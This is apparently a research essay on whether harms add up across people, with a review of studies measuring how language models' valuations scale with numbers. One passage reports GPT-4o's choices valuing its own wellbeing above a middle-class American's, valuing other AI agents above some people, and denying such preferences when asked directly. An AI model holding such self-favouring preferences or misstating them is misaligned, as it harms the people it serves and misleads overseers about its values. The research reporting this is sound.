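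A threshold for intensity also has consequences for duration. Suppose ten minutes of severe pain is shortened by a second at a time, and the number of victims is multiplied at each step. If every step makes things worse, enough one-second pains are worse than the original ten minutes. Now suppose each one-second pain is replaced with ten minutes of slightly milder pain. If that is also worse, enough of the milder pains outweigh the original one, which contradicts the threshold. A defender of the threshold must say either that shortening the pain by a second can outweigh a huge increase in victims, or that ten minutes of slightly milder pain is no worse than one second of the original.

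Some defenders accept consequences of this kind. A commenter on the original essay proposed five levels of pain, where no amount of pain at one level can outweigh any pain at the next level up. The commenter would rather prevent a one-in-10^100 chance of one second of pain at the top level than 10^100 years of pain one level down, provided those years were separate experiences that did not build on each other.

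A less extreme reply appeals to vagueness. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that at least some arguments like the one about specks get their force from this kind of vagueness. Each step may seem fine because no particular step clearly fails. Bentham's Bulldog answers that it cannot be vague whether one pain is infinitely worse than another, but this works only against views on which the difference is infinite.

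If aggregation is bounded, some number of severe pains can be worse than any number of slightly milder ones, even when the difference between one severe pain and one milder pain is finite. Suppose the badness of N severe pains is 1,000N/(N + 99), and the badness of N slightly milder pains is 990N/(N + 99). One severe pain has a badness of 10 and two milder ones have a badness of 19.6, so the first premise looks true. But 10,000 severe pains have a total badness above 990, which no number of the milder pains can reach.

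People who find the first premise obvious are probably thinking of a few victims. On a bounded view, the premise is true in those cases but false at later steps, which involve numbers nobody can picture. Bentham's Bulldog says our intuitions about vast numbers of specks are unreliable because people are scope-insensitive. That is a good reason to distrust the intuition that no number of specks could outweigh torture, but it is equally a reason to distrust intuitions about the later steps.

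A better objection to bounded aggregation is that it makes the badness of one person's suffering depend on how many others suffer. With the formula above, if a million people already suffer severe pain, the next victim adds only about a hundred-millionth as much badness as the first. This holds even if the million live in a distant galaxy, unknown to anyone on Earth. Bounded aggregation therefore violates separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not change which option is better. Ibrahim Dagher, who defends bounded aggregation in the follow-up exchange, still gives the additive view a probability of about 40%.

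### Can "worse than" go in a circle?

The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued for decades that the second premise, transitivity, is open to question. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes asking an audience of about forty people two questions. Everyone said that a pain would be better than a slightly milder one lasting two, three or five times as long. Temkin then asked them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. All but one person preferred the life with sixteen bites, no matter how long the lives lasted.

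Temkin estimates that more than 95% of the thousands of people asked over the years gave the same answers. Together, those answers are inconsistent with transitivity. Most people think a life gets worse with each step in a series that makes the pain slightly milder but much longer, starting with the torture and ending with one extra bite a month. By transitivity, the extra bites would be worse than the torture, but most people do not believe this. The example concerns a single life, so objecting only to adding harms across people does not avoid the problem.

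One response is that how good an outcome is depends on what we compare it with. Duration might decide which of two pains is worse when they are similar in intensity, while intensity might decide when they are very different. Temkin once concluded from such cases that transitivity fails. He later took the more cautious view that the two common answers and transitivity cannot all be true, and that giving up any of them has implausible results.

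Someone with cyclic preferences can lose money. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each trade and end up where they started, three pennies poorer. Transitivity also matters for ordinary decisions. Someone choosing among seven cars can compare two at a time and drop the loser, which takes six comparisons. If their preferences are cyclic, the car they end up with may depend on the order of the comparisons.

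Giving up transitivity may not even remove the strange threshold. Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher Theron Pummer's argument that there must still be some pain that could outweigh torture if enough people suffered it, and a slightly milder pain that could not outweigh torture however many people suffered it.

### The argument from risk

Another argument for adding harms starts with what people would choose for themselves. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* quotes a version by Elliott Thornley, in the tradition of the economist John Harsanyi. In it, either N people each get a speck in the eye for certain, or one of them, chosen at random, is tortured. The second option gives each person a 1/N chance of torture, and if N is large enough, each is better off with that chance than with the speck. If an option is better for everyone, it is presumably better overall, so one torture is better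 than N specks.

This argument supports a proportional response, unlike the argument with small steps. Suppose a person would accept a risk of torture of up to p to avoid a speck. One torture then balances 1/p specks. If k of the N people would suffer torture, each faces a risk of k/N, so k tortures balance k/p specks. The number of specks that balances each torture is therefore the same however many people are involved.

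Bentham's Bulldog also adapts a version by the philosopher Michael Huemer that does not involve ignorance about who we are. Sparing everyone on a planet a stubbed toe seems better than taking an inconceivably small chance of sparing one person torture. The same choice could arise in so many galaxies that taking the chance in all of them would probably prevent about one torture. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy, and what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant, it should also be better across all of them together.

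Dagher calls the risk argument the most worrying objection to bounded aggregation, but would still rather have a slightly worse speck for certain than an ordinary speck plus a minute chance of torture. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even a minute chance of torture would then outweigh every mild pleasure, so eating ice cream would be a mistake if it raised the risk of torture by one in a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros). One commenter answers that equally small chances of great joy might cancel the chances of torture. That could resolve the ice cream case, but not the original choice, where torture is by stipulation the only thing at risk.

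Everyday behavior suggests that people accept tiny risks of agony. Another commenter noted that about 8.6 in 100,000 people in rich countries died of road injuries in 2023. If one in a thousand of those deaths involved more than a minute of excruciating pain, the risk of such a death that year was about 86,000 times one in a trillion. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and a minute is far shorter than fifty years, but most people travel by road without worrying about risks of that size.

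Another critic objected that people's choices don't show which final outcome is worse, because people might sensibly ignore a tiny risk when deciding what to do. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can ask which lottery is better without anyone having to choose. I think the stronger objection rejects the move from individuals to the group. Before the draw, everyone has the same small risk. Afterwards, one person has been tortured, and no one else has lost anything comparable. Someone who cares about the strongest individual claim can say that the situation after the draw matters more.

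Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no version of limited aggregation can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk. Wu argues that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about making several choices over time, and that we should give up those principles rather than limited aggregation.

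### The repugnant conclusion

Additive views have their own unwelcome results. The best known is the repugnant conclusion, which Derek Parfit named in the 1980s. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

If populations are ranked by total welfare, a larger group with lower welfare can rank above a smaller, better-off group even when the numbers are small. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people with welfare 10 each and 101 people with welfare 1 each. The totals are 100 and 101, so the larger group ranks higher. Similarly, slightly more than a trillion people with welfare 1 would be better than ten billion people with welfare 100, whose total is one trillion.

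A critical-level view avoids this by setting c above the level of a life barely worth living. But then adding people whose lives are worth living makes the world worse if their welfare is below c.

Averaging also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Adding 100 people with welfare 1 to Sakamoto's ten people at welfare 10 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person with welfare −1 lowers it only to 9. Under averaging, creating one person whose life is worse than nothing is therefore better than creating 100 people whose lives are worth living.

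Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no ranking of populations can avoid both conclusions while also satisfying certain other attractive conditions. Sakamoto constructs a ranking that avoids both and meets several standard conditions, partly by capping the value of total welfare. But under this ranking, adding one person with zero welfare to a flourishing population can sharply lower the population's value, and no improvement in the other lives is guaranteed to make up for it. Sakamoto does not consider the ranking an acceptable solution. Some philosophers and economists now think that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should not be a central goal.

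The repugnant conclusion is about which people should exist, so it gives us little reason to doubt that saving a million existing people is a thousand times as good as saving a thousand. An average utilitarian can reject the repugnant conclusion and still value saving lives in proportion to their number, if the choice leaves the size of the population unchanged.

### Why a large background population matters

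Averaging can behave much like adding even when the number of people varies, because a choice usually affects only some of the people who ever exist. Tarsney and Thomas call everyone else the background population and prove that many non-additive views approach additive ones as that population grows.

Averaging is the simplest case. Suppose the background contains N people with average welfare m, and we add n people with welfare w. The average changes by

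(Nm + nw)/(N + n) − m = n(w − m)/(N + n).

If n is much smaller than N, this is approximately n(w − m)/N. Doubling the number of new people then almost doubles the change. The new people raise the average only if w is greater than m, so averaging gives nearly the same verdicts as a critical-level view with c = m.

If outcomes are ranked by average welfare, including a background population can reverse the choice between raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating n people with welfare 1.5. Without a background population, the first option ranks higher for every n. With a background of one quadrillion people whose average welfare is 1, the second ranks higher once n passes about 20 billion.

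Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly larger than all the future populations our actions could affect. It includes everyone who has already lived, and it may include animals and distant aliens. Its size and average welfare are highly uncertain. If the average is zero or below, averaging also leads to something like the repugnant conclusion, because adding lives barely worth living would raise the average.

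The same arithmetic applies to many bounded functions. With the bounded function from the first section's table, a million units of a good are worth about 500 times as much as a thousand. If a billion units already exist, adding a million is worth about 999 times as much as adding a thousand. A small part of a smooth curve is almost straight, so even a judge who puts an upper limit on value should respond almost proportionally to changes that are small compared with the background.

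The approximation fails when n is no longer small compared with N. Adding a trillion people to a background of a quadrillion changes the average almost in proportion to the number added, but adding a quintillion does not. Tarsney and Thomas's result also requires the judge to count the whole background, so it does not apply to a judge who considers only the people mentioned in a question.

### Checks that most theories accept

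Researchers can find some mistakes without settling these disputes. Three checks are valid under nearly every theory if the questions are worded carefully.

The first check is that more of a harm is never better. If the same people exist either way and nothing else changes, a disaster that kills a million of them cannot be better than one that kills only a thousand of those million. Someone who rejects aggregation can accept this check, because it does not require the larger disaster to be worse.

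The population must stay the same because averaging can otherwise fail the check. If average welfare is −10, adding a person with welfare −1 raises the average, even though the added life is miserable. Some forms of limited aggregation fail for a different reason. In an example from Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), a lifeboat crew can save 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, and heads for the hundred. The crew then learns that someone in the larger group is dying. On one reading of the relevance rule, the mild impairments no longer count beside a death, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the death, so the crew must turn around and save the ten. Tomlin regards this as a devastating objection to that reading. Tests that vary only the number of people suffering a single kind of harm avoid this dispute.

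The second check is that preferences do not cycle. Temkin would not take this for granted, and limited aggregation can produce cycles in pairwise choices. In Voorhoeve's example, a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, which outweigh one death, but no number of lost fingers outweighs the death. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on which other options are available, just as a promise can rule out some options without requiring us to choose the promised one.

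Tomlin distinguishes cycles in judgments about which outcomes are better from cycles in judgments about whom we ought to save. Even a utilitarian can have the second kind, for example if a candidate for rescue would be especially unhappy about losing to one particular rival. Researchers should therefore ask which outcome is worse, and keep the consequences of each option the same in every comparison. A cycle in rankings of otherwise identical disasters with different numbers of deaths would be hard to defend on any of these views.

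The third check is that the verdict stays the same whether we describe a total as a whole or in parts. A trillion people are the same people when described as a thousand groups of a billion. Someone who rejects adding up value across people can accept this check, since the description changes nothing for any individual.

Merging separate choices is more controversial. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, supposes that five lost limbs outweigh one death, and that a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. The combined choice is between preventing the lost limbs and fingers and preventing the death and paraplegia. Hart thinks we should prevent the death and paraplegia, even though each was outweighed in its separate comparison. Every form of limited aggregation must allow some such reversal, because pairing the same groups differently reverses which groups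 take priority.

Hart finds this tolerable because claims can affect one another, just as the best individual players may not make the best football team. A judge who simply adds values would see a contradiction. A fair test should therefore describe the same complete choice in two ways, without splitting it into separate decisions. It should also not require the values of the parts to sum to the value of the whole, since on a bounded view a thousand groups of a billion can together be worth far less than a thousand times the value of one group.

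## How models' ratings and choices change as numbers grow

### Small sums of money

In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg collected money ratings that are the most careful measurements of how a model's valuations grow with quantity. Each of nine post-trained models played 30 simulated participants, and each participant twice rated 20 wins and 20 losses of £0.20 to £12 in a 50:50 gamble. Every question came in a separate prompt, so the model could not see the other sums or its earlier ratings.

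All the exponents were far below 1. In the table, the rating of a £1 win comes from the fitted curve, and the scale stopped at 50.

| Model | Rating of a £1 win | Exponent for wins | Exponent for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 48 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| grok-4.3 | 28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| gemini-3-flash | 38 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| gpt-5-nano | 27 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
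| kimi-k2.5 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| llama-4-maverick | 25 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| llama-3.1-70b | 22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| gpt-5.2 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Over this sixtyfold range of sums, the rating rises by a factor of about 4.5 with the highest exponent and 1.04 with the lowest. The best-known estimate of the exponent for people is 0.88, but it comes from choices between gambles, so it is not fairly comparable with exponents from ratings.

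The limit of the scale explains only some of the flatness. gpt-4o-mini rated a £1 win at about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room to rate £12 higher. But it also rated every loss at about −30, although the scale went down to −50. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings for wins rose only from about 24 at £0.20 to 27 at £12, also well below the limit.

Marks and Vollberg tested gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5 in two further conditions. In one, each prompt included the model's earlier ratings, and in the other, the model rated all the sums in a single list. They also repeated the whole experiment with stock prices that rose or fell by 0.2% to 12%. Each cell below gives the exponent for gains, followed by the exponent for losses.

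| Task and model | Each alone | Earlier ratings in view | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, gpt-5-nano | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Money, kimi-k2.5 | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| Stocks, gpt-5-nano | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Stocks, kimi-k2.5 | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |

Comparing the wins in a list made the ratings rise more linearly with the sum. It also lowered the rating of a £1 win, from 27 to less than 2 for gpt-5-nano and from 18 to about 5 for kimi-k2.5. kimi-k2.5 seems to have put the largest win near the top of the scale and rated the others in proportion. If the list had run up to £12 million, a £12 win would probably have rated close to zero. So a model can respond proportionally within a list, but its rating of any one sum depends on what else is on the list. A 50-point scale would also be useless for proportional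 ratings over a wide range, because if a billion deaths rated −50, a thousand deaths would rate −0.00005.

Part of the change may come from the format, since a list might lead a model to spread out its answers whatever it is rating. But the exponents also rose in the condition that kept the one-question format and left earlier ratings in view, which suggests that comparison itself matters. Simulated participants in that condition varied a lot, with some giving nearly proportional ratings and others giving almost the same rating to everything. gpt-5-nano's joint ratings of money are also in doubt, because Marks and Vollberg's quality checks flagged a noticeable number of them. One of those checks looks for ratings that merely repeat the sum in the question, which would look perfectly proportional. Removing the flagged answers did not change the overall conclusions.

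The flat ratings did not reliably predict the language models' choices. Marks and Vollberg built a statistical model that valued each option according to how the same simulated participant's rated feelings changed with the amount of money. It generally explained choices no better than statistical models based on the amounts alone.

This study was about feelings, and the stakes were at most £12. A judge could feel equally calm about every sum in that range and still value lives in proportion to their number.

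### Donations to one child and to millions

Questions about victims test moral judgment more directly. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested the identifiable victim effect in 16 models from nine developers, with ten experiments and 51,955 valid answers. The models were asked to imagine earning $5 for completing a survey and to choose how many dollars to give to charity. Some prompts described one named child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, while others gave statistics about millions of hungry people. Raiyan adapted both descriptions from the experiment by Small and colleagues that later researchers failed to replicate in people.

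On average, the models gave $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the millions, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. That is about twice the average in an analysis of human studies. But about three-quarters of the answers came from runs at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's choice of words partly random. In those runs the difference was 0.10 standard deviations, the same as the human average. The average donations at both temperatures were also lower than the overall averages, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

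Individual models varied much more than this. Kimi K2.5 favored the single child by 1.56 standard deviations, and GPT-5.2 favored the millions by 0.85. Some of these results changed with the sampling temperature. At zero, GPT-5.2 favored the single child and GPT-OSS-120B favored the millions, but both preferences reversed at 0.7.

Raiyan concludes that alignment training (post-training that rewards the answers people prefer) amplifies the effect. The main evidence is Llama 3 70B, where the difference was 0.47 standard deviations in the base model, which had only been through pre-training, and 1.38 in the post-trained model. But the gap in dollars grew only from $0.86 (the base model gave $3.11 and $2.25) to $0.99 (the post-trained model gave $5.00 and $4.01). The standardized difference nearly tripled mainly because the post-trained model's answers varied less. The smaller Llama 3 8B adds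 little evidence either way, since its post-trained version gave $5 every time and its base version often failed to answer in the required format.

DeepSeek-R1, which developers trained to reason at length before answering, gave slightly more to the millions. Raiyan also told models what to think about before they answered:

| Instruction | One child | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 |
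| Think step by step about the situation and the impact of the gift | $3.26 | $2.84 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 |

The general instruction to think step by step widened the gap, even though it also mentioned how many people the money could help. Only the instruction to think about lives saved per dollar closed it. Raiyan suggests that the gap widened because each step of reasoning adds to an emotional case for the child, but did not check this against the models' reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the description of Rokia said the gift would change her life, while the statistics only described the crisis, so a model thinking about impact could favor her.

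The models correctly described the identifiable victim effect 94.5% of the time when asked about it, but explaining it to them did not reduce it. When Raiyan explained the effect before the donation question, the models gave just as much to the single child and 18 cents less to the millions. The same kind of explanation had led people to give less to the single child.

One experiment varied the number of hungry children from one child to three million. The average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38, or about 14 cents for every tenfold increase, which implies a magnitude exponent of about −0.02. The number of children explained only 6% of the variation in donations, and it made no difference to some models. The question about one child also gave her name and age, so some of the fall may come from losing those details. In a separate experiment that fully described every child, one child received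 $3.60 and a group of eight received $3.59.

A donor with $5 cannot feed three million children, so it isn't obvious that donations should rise with the number in need. As in the human studies of psychophysical numbing, the number of people at risk varies while the help on offer stays the same, so these results do not mean that models value three million lives no more than one. The fall in donations is harder to justify, because $5 probably buys about as much food in a large famine as in a small one.

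Seeing the options side by side also did not make the models more sensitive to the number of victims, as it had with amounts of money. When the models had to divide $5 between Rokia and a fund for the millions, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. The two causes differed in many ways besides the number of victims, and seeing them together does not force a model to compare the numbers.

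In every experiment except the basic comparison of one child with millions, the prompt also included an instruction to answer "as a person would", so those results may partly show how models predict people would behave.

### One human or a hundred dogs

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models a rescue problem that psychologists had already put to American adults and children. Two boats are sinking, and there is time to save only one. In some versions, one boat carries a single human and the other carries 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Other versions have one animal and up to 100 humans. Each model answered every question 50 times and could say it was unable to decide.

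Each question has a weight of log₂(2x), where x is the number of passengers on the fuller boat, so questions with more passengers count more. The weights for 1, 2, 10 and 100 passengers are 1, 2, 4.3 and 7.6, which add up to 15.0, the score for always saving the humans. A score of zero means no preference for either species.

| Respondents | Humans over dogs | Humans over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 13.4 to 15.0 | 14.3 to 15.0 |
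| Adults | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| Children aged five to nine | 0.2 | 4.6 |

Four models never saved the dogs, and six never saved the pigs. Adults were more willing than the models to let a human drown to save many animals, and children were much more willing. So the models did not simply reproduce the average adult's answers.

We can learn almost nothing from these results about how the models value additional animals. If the value a model places on dogs is proportional to their number, choosing to save one human over 100 dogs means that it values a human more than 100 times as much as one dog. If that value instead grows as the number of dogs raised to the power 0.2, the same choice means only that it values a human more than 2.5 times as much as one dog. The model might also refuse to trade a human life for any number of dogs. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to keep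 raising the number of dogs to see whether and when the model changed its answer.

However, when Jotautaitė and colleagues asked whether a human or a chimpanzee with equal cognitive capacities should get a life-saving medicine, all seven models were indifferent, while people favored the human. The models may have been responding to the question's emphasis on cognitive capacities, so their answers could change if the question emphasized something else.

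Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, each with one to five members. When models explained their choices, they appealed to outcomes, such as saving the most lives, more often if the groups differed in size, and to duties and fairness more often if the groups were equal. This difference was larger in more capable models.

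Models tended to cite duties when they reasoned before choosing, and outcomes when they chose first and explained afterwards. Group size clearly affects what models say about these dilemmas, but the study used at most five people on each side, so it doesn't show how much more models would value saving a million.

### How models represent numbers

Valuations may be flat because models represent large numbers as closer together than small ones. When a model reads a number, each of its layers produces thousands of values called activations. Researchers look for this compression by measuring how far apart the activations are for different numbers.

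AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six small models numbers near successive powers of ten. They placed the activations along a single line and calculated the ratio of each step between powers to the step before it. The ratio would be 10 if the spacing were linear and 1 if it were logarithmic.

The result depended on the method used to choose the line. Principal component analysis picks the line along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers. With this method, the ratio was between 0.54 and 1.33 in all six models, so the spacing was close to logarithmic or more compressed, though in one model the numbers were only loosely in order. The other method, partial least squares, uses the numbers to find a line that tracks them. It gave ratios between 1.15 and 4.65 for five models, and a very uncertain 14.9 for Mistral 7B.

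AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that methods of the second kind can miss the compression. But most of those ratios are still well below 10. A ratio of 2, for example, corresponds to a power function with an exponent of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30.

Larger numbers also take up more text, which could produce a similar pattern. To check this, the researchers tested strings of random letters. In two of the six models, the strings lined up in order almost as well as the numbers did, so the numbers' order may partly reflect their length.

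Cacioli measured the distances between the activations for every pair of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which didn't require choosing a line. In every layer in the second half of the two main models, differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted these distances better than differences between the numbers themselves did.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions, which Cacioli tries to reconcile. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes, which estimate a number from a weighted sum of activations, and concluded that the encoding is linear. Cacioli replies that a linear probe can succeed even if the encoding is logarithmic, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is almost straight. Levy and Geva found that models represent each digit separately, as a position on a circle. Cacioli also found signs of digit structure, but the number of digits explained only 8–15% of the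 variation in distances, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm of the number. A model may well use both logarithmic and digit-by-digit encodings, and the digit-by-digit encoding would let it compare two large numbers exactly.

A model can compress the spacing between large numbers internally and still assign value in proportion to them. For example, if it represents N as p = ln N, a later layer can recover N by calculating e^p and assign value accordingly. Some precision would be lost, since an error of 0.2 in p would make the recovered number about 22% too high or 18% too low, whatever its size. That error is small compared with the thousandfold difference between a million and a billion.

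Llama 3 8B, one of Cacioli's two main models, represented numbers on a strongly compressed scale but correctly picked the larger of two numbers written in digits 99.9% of the time. Cacioli also altered the model's activations along the direction that tracked magnitude. This shifted the model's comparisons slightly when done in an early layer, but had very little effect in a late layer, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest. The model may therefore not use that late-layer scale to compare numbers, although Cacioli altered only one direction and the model could use others.

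The money ratings give another reason to doubt that compressed perception causes flat values. gpt-5-nano's exponent for wins was 0.16 when the sums were shown one at a time and 0.98 when the same sums were shown together. gemini-3-flash's exponent was 0.15 for wins and 0.35 for losses of the same size. A fixed way of perceiving numbers cannot explain either difference.

A model could also represent every number perfectly and still give flat ratings, because the scale has a maximum or its training rewarded moderate answers.

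### Have models inherited scope insensitivity from people?

Models may have inherited scope insensitivity from people, whose writing they learn from. The best evidence is that ratings are already flat before post-training. Marks and Vollberg found an exponent of about 0.07 in a base model, Llama 3.1 405B. They call this result preliminary because they used an earlier version of the prompts, which had formatting errors and did not state the chance of winning. The provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test.

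Models can pick up a pattern in pre-training that differs from how people respond. In the same task, people rate wins and losses about equally, but the base model and eight of the nine post-trained models rated a £1 win more strongly than a £1 loss. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have learned this from language instead of experience, because positive emotional words are more common than negative ones in many kinds of text.

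Models can copy people's choices when a prompt describes them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Some prompts stated that people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the sure sum more often when it was in the currency people had preferred, though this preference weakened when it cost them more money.

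In another version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two currencies were worth the same. The models still favored Tenits. They also became more averse to losses after reading scientific papers that described loss aversion as a bias, and papers that reported a stronger bias had a larger effect.

All of this happened within a prompt, so it does not show what models learn in training. But if training has a similar effect, a paper that documents scope insensitivity could make later models trained on it less sensitive to scope.

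Many papers and textbooks describe the identifiable victim effect, often with the same story about Rokia. The original experiment failed to replicate in people, but many of Raiyan's models showed a large effect. These models may have been reproducing the published finding rather than how people behave.

Researchers could test whether a model imitates people or has learned the textbook account by using cases where people's behavior differs from that account. In the refugee-camp experiments, for example, numbing replicated in one design and reversed in the other. A model that imitates people should show the same split, while one that has learned the textbook account should show numbing in both designs. Unfamiliar stories would also help, because the model could not have read about earlier experiments that used them.

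It would also help to ask a model separately for its own judgment and for its prediction of how most people would answer. If the two are equally flat, the model may simply be imitating people. Imitation is less likely if its own judgments are much flatter than its predictions. Raiyan's instruction to answer as a person would makes the model's own judgments hard to separate from its predictions of people's answers.

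Changing the training data would give the strongest evidence about why models' answers stay flat as numbers grow. A developer could, for example, train two small models on the same text, but remove discussions of disasters, charity and cognitive biases for one of them. If both models gave equally flat answers, direct copying of those discussions could not be the main cause. Checking a model at several points in its training would take less computing and would show when the flatness appears. A maximum rating could also flatten answers without any human influence, so researchers should repeat these tests without one.

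### Tests with astronomical numbers

Raiyan's experiment varied the number of hungry children up to three million, and the models could give at most $5. A trillion is more than 300,000 times larger than three million. There is very little evidence on how models judge numbers that large, and most of it is informal.

One informal poll asked several models to choose between one human and 10^100 shrimp. A question like this reveals little about a model's value function because it uses only one number. For example, suppose a model saves the human and its value function for shrimp is a power function. The minimum value it must place on one human relative to one shrimp then depends on the function's exponent, which a single choice can't determine.

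| Exponent for shrimp | Minimum ratio of one human to one shrimp |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^100 |
| 0.2 | 10^20 |
| 0.03 | 1,000 |

A model that saves the human could value a human only slightly more than a thousand times as much as a shrimp, if it has the flattest exponent. It might instead put a ceiling on the total value of shrimp, or think that no number of shrimp can outweigh a human. It might also have learned to put humans first without considering the number. If the model saves the shrimp, the total value it places on shrimp probably grows large as their number increases, but the choice doesn't show how fast.

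The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so it could not hold 10^100 shrimp. A model might recognize a question about that many shrimp as a philosophical puzzle and give an answer it has seen philosophers defend. That answer may not match what the model would say about a trillion shrimp in a plan that someone might carry out.

A more useful test would present the same harm at many sizes, for example from ten victims up to a trillion. Researchers would put each question in a separate conversation, swap the order of the options and vary the wording, writing the number sometimes in digits and sometimes in words. They would also need gambles or trades against some other good to measure how much worse the model considers a larger harm, not just which harm it considers worse. Finally, they should ask the model which number is larger, so that they can tell whether it misread the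 numbers or gives larger harms no extra weight.

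## Exchange rates implied by models' choices

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to estimate how many lives of one kind GPT-4o treated as equal to one life of another. Some results looked alarming, and researchers have since argued about what they mean. The results came from choices about fairly small groups, so using them to predict judgments about billions of lives requires further assumptions.

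### From choices to curves

Mazeika and colleagues started with outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X could be lives saved in a certain country or years of healthy life for a certain person. Each question was a forced choice between two of these outcomes. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they report asking each question ten times in each order, which gives 20 answers per pair.

The order in which two options are presented matters because models sometimes favor the letter A or B, whichever option it labels. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked option A in both orders. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by sticking to one letter. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and across many models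 this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. On this reading, GPT-4o valued a car at about $3,000. But it might also have been indifferent at $2,000 or $6,000, so the exchange rate this method gives can be quite imprecise.

The researchers then convert the answers into utilities. The formula for this, given in the first section, comes from a Thurstonian model, a statistical model from psychology that represents each outcome's utility as a bell curve. For example, if the means of two outcomes are 1.0 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.125, the probability of choosing the first is about 84%. The researchers adjust the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

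Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 pairs in the paper's main set of 500 outcomes, because asking about every pair would be expensive. They fitted a first set of utilities to random pairs, then kept adding pairs of outcomes that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons. The final utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

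Fitted utilities can predict most choices even if some of the utilities are wrong. A critic who reran the experiments noticed that they sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's lead author, replied that some noise is normal when a method skips most of the pairs, and that the amounts were often ranked correctly when the researchers asked about every pair.

To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues then fitted the logarithmic function U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of each good. Here b is the utility of one unit, and the slope a determines how fast utility rises with the quantity N. They excluded a good if its curve's mean squared error was above 0.05. The utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a curve that barely passes is typically off by about 0.22.

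Even when the fit looks good, a small error in utility can mean a large error in quantity. If a is 0.5, a utility that is off by 0.22 corresponds to a quantity that is off by a factor of about 1.6. If a is 0.2, the factor is about 3. The error in a final exchange rate may be smaller, because errors at different quantities partly cancel when the researchers fit a curve through all the quantities.

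Finally, the researchers calculated the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. They combined the results of comparing the goods in each direction, so that the rate from the first to the second is the reciprocal of the rate from the second to the first. They then expressed every rate relative to one reference good, such as lives in the United States, or goats when they compared species.

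### What GPT-4o's choices implied in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and the same rate of Christian lives to atheist lives. Its choices also placed the value of lives in Pakistan above that of lives in China, with lives in the United States below both. These rates are now mostly of historical interest, since OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o with newer models.

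Another experiment compared the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one). GPT-4o's choices ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. The researchers add that the same model may deny preferring one country's population to another's when asked outright.

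A fairly mild preference can produce a rate of ten to one if the model responds weakly to numbers. Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.25 and lives in both countries have the same slope, a. For a rate of ten to one, the utilities of equal numbers of lives must differ by a × ln 10. The model would then choose the Japanese group over an equally large American group about 95% of the time if a is 0.5, but only about 74% of the time if a is 0.2.

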